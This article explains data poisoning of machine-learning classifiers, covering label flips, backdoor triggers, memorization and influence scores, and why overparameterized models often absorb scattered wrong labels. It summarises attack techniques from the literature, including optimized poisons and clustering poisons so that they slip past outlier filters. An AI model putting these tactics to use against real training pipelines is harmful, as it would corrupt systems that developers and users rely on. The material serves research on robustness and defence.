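# Memorization of isolated poisoned examples in overparameterized networks

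## Poisoned training data, model capacity and memorization

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds wrong or misleading examples to a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained system makes more mistakes, or particular mistakes that the attacker wants. Large neural networks can memorize a single bad example while keeping nearly all their other predictions the same, so an attacker who scatters wrong examples through the training data may gain very little. How far this protects a network depends on where the bad examples lie, and most of the relevant experiments used random mistakes rather than ones chosen by an attacker.

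Developers often gather training data from the open web. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that an outsider can post corrupted files there for a harvesting program to collect, or send bad examples directly to a system that learns from its users. According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed.

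### A small example

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs and labels each one correctly. These labeled photographs are the training set for a classifier, a function that takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and returns the label "cat" or "dog". Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, its parameters, to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly its answers disagree with the labels. The developer then measures accuracy on test photographs not used in training. Every possible photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the decision boundary is the surface in that space where the classifier's answer changes from "cat" to "dog".

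Now an attacker relabels 30 of the dogs as cats. Each of the 30 is a poisoned example, or poison, and also a label flip, because the attacker changed only the label. The poison fraction is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. Had the attacker added 30 photographs to the original 1,000, the fraction would be 30 in 1,030, or 2.9%. Much of the literature, including *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), would still call that 3%, because it divides by the number of clean examples. If a careless annotator had mixed up 30 labels at random, the result would be label noise, not poisoning.

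Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, is meant to reduce a model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack is meant to change the model's output for one chosen input, and a backdoor attack is meant to change it for any input that carries a certain mark. Accuracy on ordinary test data reveals little about a backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) stamped a small white square on some training images and gave them all one label. The trained models then assigned that label to 97 to 100% of the test images with the square, while their accuracy on unmarked images mostly stayed close to its original level. Claims that large networks resist scattered poisons are about indiscriminate poisoning.

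### One boundary for every input

Early targets were easy to poison because each training example affected statistics that the model used for all later inputs. SpamBayes, an email filter, estimated from its training messages how strongly each word indicated spam. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack that put spam messages full of words from legitimate email into the training set. The filter then became more likely to classify any legitimate message containing those words as spam.

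A linear classifier shows the same weakness more clearly. It multiplies each input feature, such as a pixel value or word count, by a weight, then adds the products and a constant. The sign of the resulting score, w·x + b, determines its answer, where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b the constant. The decision boundary is a single flat surface, or a straight line if there are only two features. Changing w to fit one example alters scores throughout the input space, including those of inputs far from that example.

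The linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard target in this literature, shows how much one example can matter. It chooses w and b to keep the hinge loss low, usually with a penalty on large weights. For an example with label y, either +1 or −1, the hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

An example well on the correct side of the boundary has zero loss, and one on the boundary has a loss of 1. A poison with the label −1 and a score of +10 has a loss of 11, as much as eleven clean examples on the boundary combined. Training can reduce that loss only by moving the boundary that all inputs share. The poison's effect on the weights also grows with the size of x, which is why attackers favor extreme points.

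Koh and colleagues illustrated this with synthetic points from two classes. A linear SVM trained on the clean points separates them well, but a small amount of poisoned data moves the line substantially and produces a high test error. They then attacked real text data with poisons optimized using knowledge of the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. With 3% poisons, a spam classifier's error on the Enron email collection rose from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's error rose from 12% to 29%. The errors rose even though filters removed suspicious-looking points before training.

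Not every linear model is this fragile. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the best available attacks, again at 3%, on undefended linear SVMs. Error rose by 31.9 percentage points on Enron but by only 2.4 on the task of telling 1 from 7 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their explanation rests on how well the clean classes separate and how extreme a poison the application permits. They prove that the test error after the best possible attack is at most

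clean loss + ε × ℓ(s).

Here ε is the number of poisons relative to clean examples, s is the spread of the permitted poisons along the clean model's weight vector, and ℓ(s) is the loss of a point that far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, which for the hinge loss is 1 + s. At ε = 3%, a spread of 1 adds at most 6 percentage points to the bound, and a spread of 10 adds 33. Pixel values have a fixed range and the digits 1 and 7 lie well apart, whereas the permitted Enron poisons can be very extreme compared with the gap between the classes. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking these measures to the damage across real datasets is correlational, and their exact account of the optimal attack covers only a simple one-dimensional model.

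More flexible models tend to lose less accuracy when trained on the same wrong labels. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested a simple label-flip attack at a 3% poisoning rate. The attack changed labels by a fixed rule, without randomness or optimization. On MNIST, logistic regression, a linear classifier, lost 1.52 percentage points of accuracy, while a three-layer neural network lost 0.05 and a convolutional network, designed for images, lost 0.01. These losses correspond to 152, five and one additional errors on the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the larger network ResNet-18 lost 0.16 points.

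This also happens in other kinds of models. Khan and Abusaqer also replaced labels at random, so that part of their work tests label noise, although they describe it as an attack. With 20% of the MNIST labels wrong, logistic regression lost 7.05 percentage points of accuracy and a linear SVM lost 4.95, while a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost 0.75. They used one random seed and 2,000 test images, so the forest's loss was only 15 images and could easily have been somewhat larger or smaller.

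### Capacity and memorization

An overparameterized network has enough parameters to fit every label in its training set, even arbitrary ones. A network interpolates the training set when it does fit every label, including the wrong ones. Ordinary training often comes close. Feldman and Zhang (2020) write in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that training accuracy is typically 95 to 100%, even when test accuracy is much lower, and that networks usually fit mislabeled images and images with no recognizable trace of their class.

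A large number of parameters does not by itself protect a model from poisoning. The attack on the Enron classifier worked even though there were 5,116 features and only 4,137 clean training messages, so a linear model without a penalty on its weights could probably have fitted almost any labels. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty generally made the attack more damaging, which they attribute to the model having more trouble fitting the poisons and the clean messages together. But with the penalty at a tenth of its usual strength, one of their three attacks still produced an error of 22% when the defender filtered out points far from the center of their class. They also cite experiments with no filtering and few training images in which a weaker penalty helped the attacker.

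Fitting an example is also different from memorizing it. A network that has trained on hundreds of ordinary dogs will probably label one more correctly whether or not that photograph was in the training set. Feldman and Zhang therefore compare training with the example and training without it. Let S be the training set, A the training procedure, and h a model that the procedure produces. The memorization score of example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, is

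mem(A, S, i) = Pr(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S) − Pr(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without i).

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the random initial weights. For one of the 30 dog photographs that the attacker relabeled as cats, models might answer "cat" in 95% of runs when trained with the photograph and in 10% when trained without it. The score would then be 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The formula uses the label in the training set, so a high score here means that the network has memorized the wrong label.

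Influence applies the same comparison to a test example j, with input x′ⱼ and correct label y′ⱼ:

infl(A, S, i, j) = Pr(h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, training on S) − Pr(h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, training on S without i).

The memorization score is thus an example's influence on itself. Suppose the models correctly label a test photograph of a different dog in 97% of runs with the poison and 98% without it. The poison's influence on that photograph is −0.01. For a test photograph of the same dog that the attacker relabeled, the figures might be 40% and 90%, an influence of −0.50. The poison's average influence over the test set is its effect on expected accuracy. If its influence is −0.50 on five of 1,000 test photographs and zero on the rest, accuracy falls by a quarter of a percentage point, even though the poison's memorization score is 0.85.

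Measuring these quantities directly, by leaving out one example at a time, would take on the order of five million training runs for 50,000 training examples and a standard error of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. They used the results to study which examples networks memorize and whether memorizing them helps accuracy.

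Both formulas remove only one example at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of several similar ones. If an attacker adds ten nearly identical dog images labeled "cat", a model trained on nine of them will probably still classify the tenth as a cat. Each image then has a low memorization score and little measured influence, even though together the ten may have changed the model's prediction for every similar dog.

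### The buffer argument

The case for expecting little harm from scattered poisons, the buffer argument, combines four claims. Each could fail while the others hold.

1. The network has room to fit the poison. It can reproduce the wrong label without giving up correct labels elsewhere in the training set.
2. The fit stays local. Predictions change close to the poison, in the network's own representation of the data, and hardly at all farther away.
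3. Few test inputs fall in the affected region. This depends on the data as well as the network, since the same small region might contain no test photographs or a great many.
4. Poisons do not reinforce one another. The damage from many is no greater than the sum of what each would do alone.

If all four claims hold, the total damage is at most the sum of the damage from each poison. Thirty poisons that each spoil the answers for 0.01% of test inputs would then lower accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Without the last claim, this sum is not a valid bound, and thirty poisons could do far more damage.

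Test accuracy alone cannot show which of the claims is true. Lu and colleagues measured very small drops in test accuracy under label flips, but these would appear whether the networks had memorized the wrong labels locally or left many of them unfitted. Memorized poisons are also not necessarily harmless. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) concludes that networks memorize mislabeled poisons because this lowers the training loss, but it also cites an account in which mislabeled examples distort the network's internal representation and damage its performance on new data.

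An attacker who controls labels can always pick them at random, so the damage from random flips is only a lower bound on what that attacker could do with the same poison fraction. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained a linear SVM on 100 handwritten digits. When they added one digit with a flipped label, the error was 2 to 5%. They then adjusted that digit's pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the model's loss on separate validation data, and the error rose to 15 to 20%. In one case the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. These were selected runs on a very small training set, and Lu and colleagues later found that the attack weakens as the training set grows, even with the poison fraction held at 3%.

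Attackers can also coordinate where they place their poisons, whereas independent errors line up only by chance. Koh and colleagues used this to evade a filter that discards any point far from its nearest neighbors. The filter catches a lone outlier but misses several poisons placed side by side, because they are one another's neighbors. The model is also more likely to fit poisons that are grouped this way, because fitting one means fitting all of them. Koh and colleagues proved that for a two-class linear SVM, under mild conditions, poisons at just two distinct points, one for each class, can produce any model that a more scattered set of the same size could.

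## How a flexible model fits one wrong label and leaves most predictions unchanged

Suppose that y always equals x, and a small dataset records y correctly at every x except 0.4, where the value is badly wrong. A least-squares line shifts toward the bad point, which makes its predictions wrong over nearly the whole range. A more flexible curve can follow y = x, leave it just before 0.4 to pass through the bad point, and return just after. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, use this example to argue that a model that fits noise exactly can be less affected by it than a model too rigid to do so.

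To leave most predictions unchanged, a model that fits a wrong label must also limit its wrong predictions to a small region around that point. Their second example divides a square into a 20 × 20 grid and places 20 training points so that no two share a row or column. The correct label is +1 everywhere, but five of the points are labeled −1. A classifier that predicts −1 only in the five cells containing those points is wrong on 5 of 400 cells, or 1.25% of the square. A classifier that uses only the horizontal coordinate must predict −1 in the whole column around each mislabeled point, so it is wrong on 25% of the square. Both fit all 20 labels. With three coordinates instead of two, the cell-by-cell classifier would be wrong on only 5 of 8,000 cells.

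### Averaging shrinks the spikes

Wyner and colleagues call a classifier's surface "spiked-smooth" when it is steady over most of the input space but changes abruptly in tiny regions around noisy points, though they don't formally define the term. Their main examples are two methods that combine many decision trees, each of which divides the input space into boxes by applying thresholds to single features.

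A random forest trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, then takes a majority vote. Any given example appears in about 63% of the samples, so most trees vote for the wrong label at the exact location of a mislabeled example, and the forest fits it. The box around that point is often a thin strip whose direction and width differ from tree to tree. A nearby location may lie inside the strip in one tree but outside it in most others, so the forest predicts the clean label there.

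AdaBoost builds trees in sequence, giving more weight to examples that earlier trees got wrong, then adds up the trees' weighted votes. The averaging is less obvious here, but a long run can be split into blocks of consecutive rounds that each fit the training set on their own. In a five-dimensional simulation with ten blocks of ten rounds, the blocks made many of their mistakes in different places. Over 200 repetitions, disagreement with the best possible classifier fell from 19% after the first block to 15% after all ten.

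In the simplest test, the correct answer was +1 everywhere in a square, but 80 of the 400 training points (20%) were labeled −1 at random, which makes this a test of label noise rather than poisoning. One-nearest-neighbor, which copies the label of the closest training point, was correct on 79% of the square. AdaBoost was correct on 87% and a random forest on 94%, although all three methods fitted every wrong label. One-nearest-neighbor does worst because it predicts −1 everywhere that is closer to a wrongly labeled point than to any other training point. With a fifth of the labels wrong, those regions cover about a fifth of the square.

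A rule that always predicted +1 would have scored 100% on that test, so Wyner and colleagues also tried a problem in which the correct label varied. They gave points inside and outside a circle in the square different correct labels, then made 10% of the labels wrong at random. No classifier can have an error below 10% on new data with the same noise. AdaBoost and the random forest had errors of about 13%, compared with 20% for nearest-neighbor and 18% for a single small tree, which was too simple to trace the circle.

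The effect was much stronger in 20 dimensions. With 5,000 training points, again 20% of them mislabeled, AdaBoost wrongly predicted −1 on 14.3% of new points after nine rounds, but on only 8 of 10,000 after 1,000 rounds. A random forest made one mistake. (The paper's text gives AdaBoost's prediction on those eight points as +1. This is a slip, because +1 is the correct label and the paper also reports 99.92% agreement with the best possible rule.) AdaBoost's accuracy also improved on test points placed 0.1 away from each mislabeled training point, where nearest-neighbor was wrong every time. Two random points in a 20-dimensional unit cube are typically about 1.8 apart, so these test points were very close to the mislabeled ones.

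Averaging had a smaller advantage on real data, where it removed much, but not all, of the error that wrong labels added. Wyner and colleagues flipped 100 random labels in a training set of about 3,800 recorded vowels, each described by five numbers. Nearest-neighbor's test error rose from 10.5% to 12.6%, almost exactly the increase expected if 2.6% of test points take their prediction from a flipped label. AdaBoost's error rose from 9.0% to 10.2%, and the random forest's from 9.4% to 10.0%.

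### The exact effect of one added example

Decision trees do not give a simple formula for the influence of one wrong label, but kernel methods do. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, give the standard formula for the minimum-norm interpolator, the function that fits every label while keeping a kernel-specific measure of size and roughness as low as possible:

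f_S(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y.

Here S is the training set, X its inputs and y its labels. The row k(x, X) lists the similarities between x and each training input, and the matrix K lists the similarities among the training inputs.

Now add an example with input x₀ and label y₀. Define the kernel that is left after conditioning on the existing data:

K_S(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x′).

This is the part of the similarity between x and x′ that the existing training inputs do not already account for. The new prediction is

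f_new(x) = f_S(x) + (y₀ − f_S(x₀)) × K_S(x, x₀) / K_S(x₀, x₀).

At any existing training input, the subtraction in K_S gives zero, so the added term is zero and the new function still fits all the old labels. At x₀ the ratio is 1, so the new function equals y₀. The new function is also a weighted sum of similarities to the n + 1 training inputs. If the enlarged similarity matrix is invertible, only one such sum fits all n + 1 labels, and that sum is the minimum-norm interpolator.

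The change in the prediction at x is thus the residual, y₀ − f_S(x₀), multiplied by the ratio. The residual is the gap between the new label and the old prediction at x₀, and the ratio determines how much of that gap is added to the prediction at x. The formula holds for any label, whether it comes from chance or from an attacker.

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the model predicts +1 at both x₀ and a test input x. If an attacker adds x₀ with the label −1, the residual is −2 and the prediction at x becomes 1 − 2 × ratio, which is negative only where the ratio exceeds 1/2. The threshold is the same if the attacker flips the label of an existing training example, because the label then changes by 2.

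If the ratio falls with distance r as exp(−r² / 2L²), where L sets how quickly similarity fades, it exceeds 1/2 out to

r = L √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 L.

If test inputs are spread evenly over a square of side 1 and L = 0.01, this region contains about 0.04% of them. The share could be much larger, such as a tenth, if test inputs cluster there. Predictions for inputs near the decision boundary also flip more easily. A clean prediction of +0.2 changes sign wherever the ratio exceeds 0.1, which extends the radius to about 2.15L.

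The smooth decay in this example is an assumption, since K_S depends on where the other training points lie. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, the kernel itself is exp(−r² / 2L²), and there is one clean point at distance L on each side of the poison. The ratio is then zero at both clean points, and the radius at which it falls to 1/2 shrinks from 1.18L to about 0.64L. Beyond the clean points, the ratio becomes negative, reaching about −0.57 at a distance of 1.8L. A poison with a residual of −2 would raise predictions there by about 1.1, enough to flip a clean −1 unless other training points prevented it. With a rougher kernel, exp(−r / L), the change on a line stops exactly at the nearest clean point on each side.

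### How clean neighbors limit a spike

The same formula explains how a model can fit a wrong label exactly and still follow the majority of labels nearby. Haas and colleagues construct a "spiky-smooth" kernel by adding a very narrow kernel of height ρ to an ordinary smooth one. The narrow kernel is practically zero between any two different training inputs, so it only adds ρ to each diagonal entry of the similarity matrix. Ridge regression also adds a constant to the diagonal, which makes it average out noise instead of fitting it. The model therefore predicts almost the same values as ridge regression away from the training points. At each training point, a narrow spike adds the difference between the ridge regression prediction and the label, so the model fits the label exactly.

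If a poison has m clean neighbors in nearly the same place and ρ is small, the ratio in the update formula is approximately 1/(m + 1) just outside the poison's own spike. With nine clean neighbors, the prediction there falls from +1 to +0.8, the average of nine labels of +1 and one of −1. It reaches −1 only inside the spike. This protection depends on the neighbors being clean, and a group of poisons in the same place could outweigh them.

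Standard kernels lack these spikes. Haas and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of them, fitting random noise causes an error that persists as the training set grows, if the number of input dimensions stays fixed. Each noisy label disturbs a region whose volume is on the order of 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. But the number of noisy labels grows in proportion to n, so the total disturbed volume does not shrink. A single poisoned example can therefore be harmless even though poisoning a constant fraction of the training set does damage.

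### Noise in many weak directions

With many input dimensions, a model can fit noisy labels without narrow spikes. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens for a linear model with more weights than training examples. They study the smallest-norm weight vector that fits all n training labels exactly.

Their answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For each k, set aside the k strongest directions and define two effective ranks for the rest:

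r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

Both count the remaining directions in a way that gives little credit to those with negligible variance. If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. This separates a few strong directions from a long tail of weak ones. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then adds

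σ² × (k\*/n + n/R_k\*)

to the expected squared error. Bartlett and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds, so overfitting is benign only if both terms go to zero. There must be far fewer strong directions than training examples, and the weak directions must have an effective rank far larger than the number of examples. A further condition, that r₀/n also goes to zero, ensures that the model can learn the true relationship in the first place.

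For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.001. Then k\* is 10, provided the fixed multiple is below 100, and both terms equal 0.01. Fitting all of the noise therefore adds error on the order of 2% of the noise variance.

The model can fit one wrong label with little effect on other predictions because the components of different inputs along the weak directions barely overlap. One input varies very little along any single weak direction, but over all 100,000 of them its squared length is about 100. The inner product of two different inputs over these directions is typically only about 0.3. To fit an error of 2 in one label, the model can add 2/100 of that input's component along the weak directions to its weights. This changes the prediction for the training input by 2 but the prediction for a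 new input by only about 0.006. If all 1,000 labels have errors of that size with random signs, the shifts partly cancel and add up to about 0.2. The square of this total is about 1% of the squared label error, which is the n/R term.

The k\*/n term comes from the strong directions, which heavily affect predictions for new inputs. Only about 10/1,000 of the squared size of a random pattern of 1,000 label errors lies along the ten strong directions, so the pattern has little effect on the weights that matter most. An attacker could instead change the labels of all inputs with a high value along one strong direction. The model can fit these errors with a small change to that direction's weight, which alters predictions for a large share of new inputs. The theorem does not cover such attacks because it assumes that the label errors average zero at every input.

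Overfitting random noise is also benign only under strict conditions. If the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, the kth largest variance must decrease at almost exactly one rate, slightly faster than 1/k. A much wider range of rates works in finite spaces with many more dimensions than examples. The norm and the data distribution can also matter. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), whether overfitting is benign can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data, for instance when the model minimizes the sum of the absolute values of its weights instead of the sum of their squares.

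### What carries over to trained networks

For a single small training step, the network version of the update formula follows directly from calculus. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, consider a step of gradient descent on one example x₀. To first order, the change in the output at another input x, divided by the change at x₀, is

g(x) · g(x₀) / (g(x₀) · g(x₀)),

where g(x) lists how sensitive the output at x is to each parameter. This is the same kind of ratio as before, with the inner product of sensitivities as the kernel, but it has not been conditioned on the other training examples. It describes one step, not the outcome of a whole training run.

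In a linear model with a constant term, the ratio is (x · x₀ + 1) / (x₀ · x₀ + 1), which does not necessarily shrink as x gets farther from x₀. In a wide two-layer network with random weights, this expression is multiplied by the share of the neurons active at x₀ that are also active at x. Dissimilar inputs tend to activate different neurons, so a training step on one has less effect on the other.

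Experiments give uneven support for the claim that the effect stays local in practice. On two synthetic datasets, He and Su found correlations of −0.97 and −0.92 between the distance from x₀ and the size of the change in nonlinear networks, compared with −0.48 and −0.14 in linear ones. They then used the ratios to sort unlabeled images into two classes. A convolutional network's ratios separated handwritten fives from nines with 97.6% accuracy, but a small residual network's best result on six pairs of CIFAR-10 classes was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. A later study, *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021), also found that updates mainly change predictions on related data, beginning very early in training.

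The full kernel formula applies approximately to networks so wide that training hardly changes their sensitivities, because such networks behave like linear models with a fixed kernel. Ordinary networks learn new features as they train, which changes the kernel, so for them the formula and its radius of 1.18L are only an analogy. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem does not strictly cover even the very wide networks, because it assumes that the inputs have independent components along their principal directions, a setting they describe as "somewhat unrealistic".

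The preference for small norms is also well established only in simpler models, such as linear regression, where gradient descent started from zero provably finds the minimum-norm fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that no general theorem connects a low norm, or any other kind of simplicity in an individual model, to good predictions on new data. Bartlett and colleagues obtain such a connection only by making assumptions about the data. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, only conjecture that a trained deep network is the sum of a simple, useful part and a spiky, harmless part.

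An experiment by Haas and colleagues provides direct evidence against narrow spikes in standard networks. They trained a two-layer network with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points around a circle. With ReLU, the usual activation function, which keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, the network fitted the noise with broad bends and predicted poorly between the points. When they added a tiny, rapid oscillation to the activation function, the network fitted the same points with narrow spikes and predicted almost as well as possible.

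Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, found broad fits in deep image classifiers too. They measured how the loss changed as they altered each training image by increasing amounts, for example by shifting it or changing its colors. Networks just large enough to fit all the labels fitted them sharply, while much larger networks fitted them smoothly and kept predicting a wrong training label over a large volume around the mislabeled image.

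A mislabeled dog photograph can therefore cause the network to misclassify many altered copies of that photograph. The affected region is wider than a needle-thin spike, but this does not show that the network will misclassify many other dogs. Gamba and colleagues measured volumes made up of variations on a single image, and a large volume of that kind may contain few photographs that anyone would take.

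## What experiments with random labels show

The buffer argument assumes that a network has room to fit a wrong label without giving up correct ones. This is easier to test than whether the fit stays local. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test. Each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images was given a label picked at random from the ten classes, and standard networks were trained on them with the same settings as for the correct labels. This was an extreme case of label noise rather than poisoning. The new labels had nothing to do with the images, so a network could fit them only by memorizing them.

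A small version of the image network Inception fitted all 50,000 random labels. It had 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 per training image. Its accuracy on the test images was 9.78%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Other networks gave similar results. The results below are for training without weight decay, dropout or altered copies of the images, which are common ways to limit overfitting.

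| Network and dataset | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three-hidden-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% / 59.80% | 95.20% / 0.11% |

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on these images with random labels, it fitted 95.20% of the labels without dropout and weight decay, and 91.18% with them. They did not tune the training for random labels, and they think some tuning would probably have raised the 95.20% to 100%.

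This experiment showed that training is not confined to a limited set of simple models. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a procedure confined to such a set, however many parameters the network had, would have failed to fit random labels. Training accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 100% with both true and random labels, so a developer cannot tell from 100% training accuracy how many labels are wrong.

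Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs with d features each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, this comes to 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception had. The proof projects each input onto a line, turning it into a single number. Each hidden neuron switches on between two neighboring numbers, so the weights can be set in order from the smallest number to the largest, each fitting one more label without changing the outputs for earlier inputs.

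A network built this way would have plenty of capacity to memorize poisoned examples but very little protection against them, so capacity alone does not guarantee a local fit. Its output depends on an image only through that one number, so a wrong label can change the prediction for every image with a similar number, however different the images look. The same thing happened in the grid example, where the classifier that used only the horizontal coordinate got whole columns wrong.

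The fully random experiment cannot test for a local fit either, because it leaves no correct predictions to damage. In a second version, which is closer to poisoning, Zhang and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 label with a random class with probability p. Some replacements match the original label by chance, so the expected share of changed labels is p − p/K for K classes (*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). With ten classes, that is 45% at p = 0.5 and 90% at p = 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption. They learned from the remaining correct labels while memorizing the wrong ones, but their test error rose steadily with p until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

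### Newer networks

Current architectures have the same ability. To study memorization in ordinary training, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained ViT-B/32, a transformer for images, on ImageNet with its usual labels. They also gave each image a second label, picked at random from 100,000, and trained one extra layer to predict it from the network's final representation of the image. Only the extra layer learned from the random labels. By the end of training, it predicted about 70% of them correctly, whereas a layer attached to an untrained network could not fit them. Ordinary training had therefore produced a representation specific enough for a single layer to pick out most of the training images.

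Networks that fit the same random labels can still make different predictions on other images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different initial weights on the same random labeling of CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they became more confident during training but also disagreed more with one another. Across the networks, the predicted labels for test images were spread evenly over the ten classes. If the networks had all copied the label of the most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity, they would have agreed on the test images too.

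This suggests that, averaged over many training runs, a memorized random label has little influence on predictions for unseen images, which are correct about 10% of the time with or without it. But each network still gave confident, arbitrary answers. The labels also had no correct pattern that could have constrained those answers, as the labels in a training set with a few poisons would.

Attri and Guth also found that networks do not memorize each label independently. According to the curve they fitted to their results, a network needs nearly 60 passes through the data to fit 95% of the labels when there are 3,125 randomly labeled images, but only about 36 when there are 50,000. They have not identified the cause. One simple reason to expect that poisons don't reinforce one another is that the network stores each in a separate place, and the finding weakens that reason. However, it concerns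 the speed of memorization, not the damage to other predictions.

Networks have a limited capacity to memorize. In the same experiments, doubling the number of randomly labeled images required a network about a third wider. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) likewise found an upper limit for language models, although models with enough capacity memorized small datasets completely. Larger models also memorize faster. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), which used random binary sequences, large models could memorize a sequence after seeing it once. At the small poison fractions typical of attacks, limited capacity is unlikely to decide the outcome.

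### Wrong labels that cancel out

A network trained on wrong labels can also classify accurately without memorizing them. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added copies of them with random labels. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a four-layer convolutional network still classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly. With ten per clean label, a 101-layer ResNet scored 85% on CIFAR-10. With five, an 18-layer ResNet scored 70% on ImageNet, where an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five.

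These networks could not have memorized all the wrong labels, because a classifier gives one answer per image and each MNIST image appeared about 101 times with conflicting labels. Memorizing each image's most common label would have given the correct answer for only about 15% of the images. On average, 11 of the 101 labels were correct and each wrong class had ten, and that lead of one is much smaller than the random variation in the counts. To reach 91% accuracy, the network had to combine the labels of many similar images.

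Rolnick and colleagues explain this by how training adjusts the weights. Each step lowers the average loss on a batch of examples. Random labels push the predictions toward all classes about equally, so in a large batch they mostly cancel out, while the correct labels all push toward the right class. Suppose there are m classes and α random labels for each clean one. With an infinitely large batch, the loss on an image is proportional to

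−log p_c − (α/m) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_m),

where p₁ to p_m are the predicted probabilities of the classes and p_c is that of the correct one. This is lowest when

p_c = (1 + α/m) / (1 + α)

and every other class has probability (α/m) / (1 + α). For α = 100 and m = 10, the correct class gets 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%. The network is then almost completely uncertain, but its top answer is still correct. When Rolnick and colleagues trained a small network on this loss directly, its accuracy on MNIST did not fall as α increased. With actual random labels, it lost less accuracy when the batches were larger.

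Averaging works only with enough clean data. On MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The number needed grew slightly faster than the ratio of random to clean labels. The results of Rolnick and colleagues look so different from those of Zhang and colleagues partly because Rolnick and colleagues added random labels without removing clean ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues overwrote correct labels with random ones. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones.

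A network's tolerance of wrong labels also depends on how they are spread across classes. In another MNIST test, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong class more common than the others for each digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that wrong class was nearly as common as the correct one. An attacker can give all poisons of one kind the same wrong label so that they no longer cancel out, but the poisons would still have to be about as numerous as the correct labels among similar inputs.

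Memorization and averaging therefore protect a network in different ways. A network that memorizes a poisoned example reproduces its wrong label but changes little else, whereas averaging keeps a network from reproducing wrong labels because similar examples with correct labels outweigh them. Test accuracy can be high in either case. In a control experiment, Rolnick and colleagues put the random labels on new MNIST digits instead of repeating the clean ones, so that a network could in principle have memorized them. Test accuracy was essentially the same, but we can't tell from this whether the network memorized the labels.

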